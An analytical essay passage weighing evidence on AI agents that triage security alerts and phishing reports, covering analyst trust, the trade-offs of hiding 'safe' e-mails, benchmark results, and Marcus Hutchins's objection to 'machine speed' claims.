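Some of the analysts' trust in the agent in Bono's trial was reasonable. They had been told that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of their queues. Analysts without the agent cleared only 65% of the harmless e-mails. The order of the queue may also have had an effect, because the analysts who saw verdicts reached the missed attack only after all the e-mails marked malicious.

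The analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They were not statistically significantly more likely than the other group to repeat the agent's false alarm, and they spent about 53% more time on malicious e-mails.

### Hiding the "safe" e-mails

Microsoft's product closes e-mails that its agent considers safe, so analysts never see them. Bono calculated that analysts who saw only the rest would find 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute as analysts without the agent. About 83% of that gain came from having fewer e-mails to read, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The 6.5 figure is for an agent that makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, and 20% of e-mails malicious, the figure was 3.1.

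At 80% recall, the agent hides a fifth of the malicious e-mails from analysts. Analysts confirm 88% of the rest, so overall recall is about 70%, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. The trial was too small to tell whether this difference was real, so it is weak evidence that the agent does not reduce protection.

Bono argues that there is little point in showing analysts the e-mails the agent calls safe, because they mostly agree with it. Whether this holds depends on how much damage a missed attack does. If 100 reported e-mails include 12 malicious ones and the agent has 80% precision and recall, it hides about 88 e-mails, two or three of them malicious. Analysts who checked all 88 with the verdict visible would find one or two of the malicious ones, at the trial's rate, and would wrongly flag about 12 harmless ones. A company could instead have analysts check a random sample of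 the hidden e-mails without seeing the verdict, which would also let it estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) is more reassuring about trust, but it tests a different kind of mistake. It studied an AI assistant that drafts alert reports in a working SOC. The assistant and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

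Only one was a clear error by the assistant. A computer had looked up its public address through a harmless service, which some malware also does. The alert linked to an example of such malware as background, and the assistant treated the link as evidence about the computer. The researchers conclude that analysts stayed vigilant. But Bono's analysts also questioned "malicious" verdicts, and their problem was with "safe" ones.

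### The case for AI triage

The strongest argument for AI triage is that many alerts would otherwise go unread. Antipov cites a survey of 1,450 security staff in which organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% of them unaddressed. The survey came from Vectra AI, which sells detection products, and it relies on respondents' estimates. If the 63% figure is roughly right, an AI that makes mistakes may still be better than leaving most alerts unaddressed.

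Several studies that directly measured triage support this. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts from one data set and 34 of 35 from another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96 and 31 right. The second set was drawn from CICIDS2017, whose labels have many errors, and had only five real attacks. Each model missed one of them.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases. It recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The study gives typical ranges of 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts. The comparison is rough because those ranges come from general data on security operations centres, not from analysts judging the same cases. The agent did worst on false alarms about password guessing, dismissing 61.0% of them.

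A large model isn't always necessary. The system by Tsegai and colleagues, in which a separate agent challenges each decision, reached an F1 of 0.952 with an open 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.958 for the main model on the full set of alerts. The agent that judges the disputes corrected 31 wrong decisions and overturned no right ones. This suggests that much of the gain came from how the investigation was organised.

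The main evidence on the other side is *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). A language model reviewed every alert from a detector in simulated runs that included changes such as a reorganisation and a holiday. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown part of an attack. The detector had caught 39 of 73 attacks, and only 22 to 27 of them still had an open alert after the model's review.

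That agent missed a third to a half of the attack alerts and passed on about 10% of false alarms, while the SIR-Bench agent missed 3% of attacks but passed on about 27% of false alarms. A company could probably shift the balance between the two errors with different instructions, but neither study shows one agent keeping both low.

Even the worse result might beat leaving 63% of alerts unread. A SOC that read a random 37% of its alerts would see about 37% of the attack alerts, while the model kept 47–64% of them. Real SOCs do better than random because they read the most severe alerts first. Closing an alert also makes it look resolved, whereas an unread alert stays open in the queue.

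Antipov suggests that companies let an AI investigate freely within set limits, but restrict much more strictly its right to close investigations, block systems or lock out employees. He warns that agents depend on basic records that many companies keep badly. If a server's clock is wrong or it has stopped sending logs, an agent may produce a convincing but false account, or take missing records as a sign that nothing happened.

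Evidence from live use still comes mostly from vendors. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* (2026) reports on 120 days of data from an agent that looks for hidden attacks in the networks of tens of thousands of customers. The agent found activity that existing alerts had missed, but the results come from Microsoft's own environment and data.

### Marcus Hutchins's objection

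Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, thinks companies are investing in the wrong thing. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), he disputes vendors' claims that attackers now move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them.

Attacks have been automatic for decades. In 2003, the number of systems infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting.

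Hutchins also argues that most criminals have little reason to use generative AI yet, because they can buy good tools as a service. The group that used AI agents to develop ways past antivirus products shows that some criminals have started, but one group isn't evidence of what most criminals do. Hutchins concludes that proactive defences stop even the fastest attacks, and that none of them is especially new or needs AI.

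This is a strong argument against buying AI to match attackers' speed, but a weaker one against AI triage, whose main purpose is to save analysts' time. Hutchins's history is also about attacks that spread automatically, while Bono's phishing e-mails work by persuading a person.

Still, better prevention would have stopped some of the attacks that were hard to detect. The mining attack at Tencent's customers began with a weak database password, and one of the break-ins at the US supercomputing centre began with a badly configured database. Fixing either problem would not have required machine learning. Neither fix would have stopped the insider who mined cryptocurrency at the same centre, because that person already had access.
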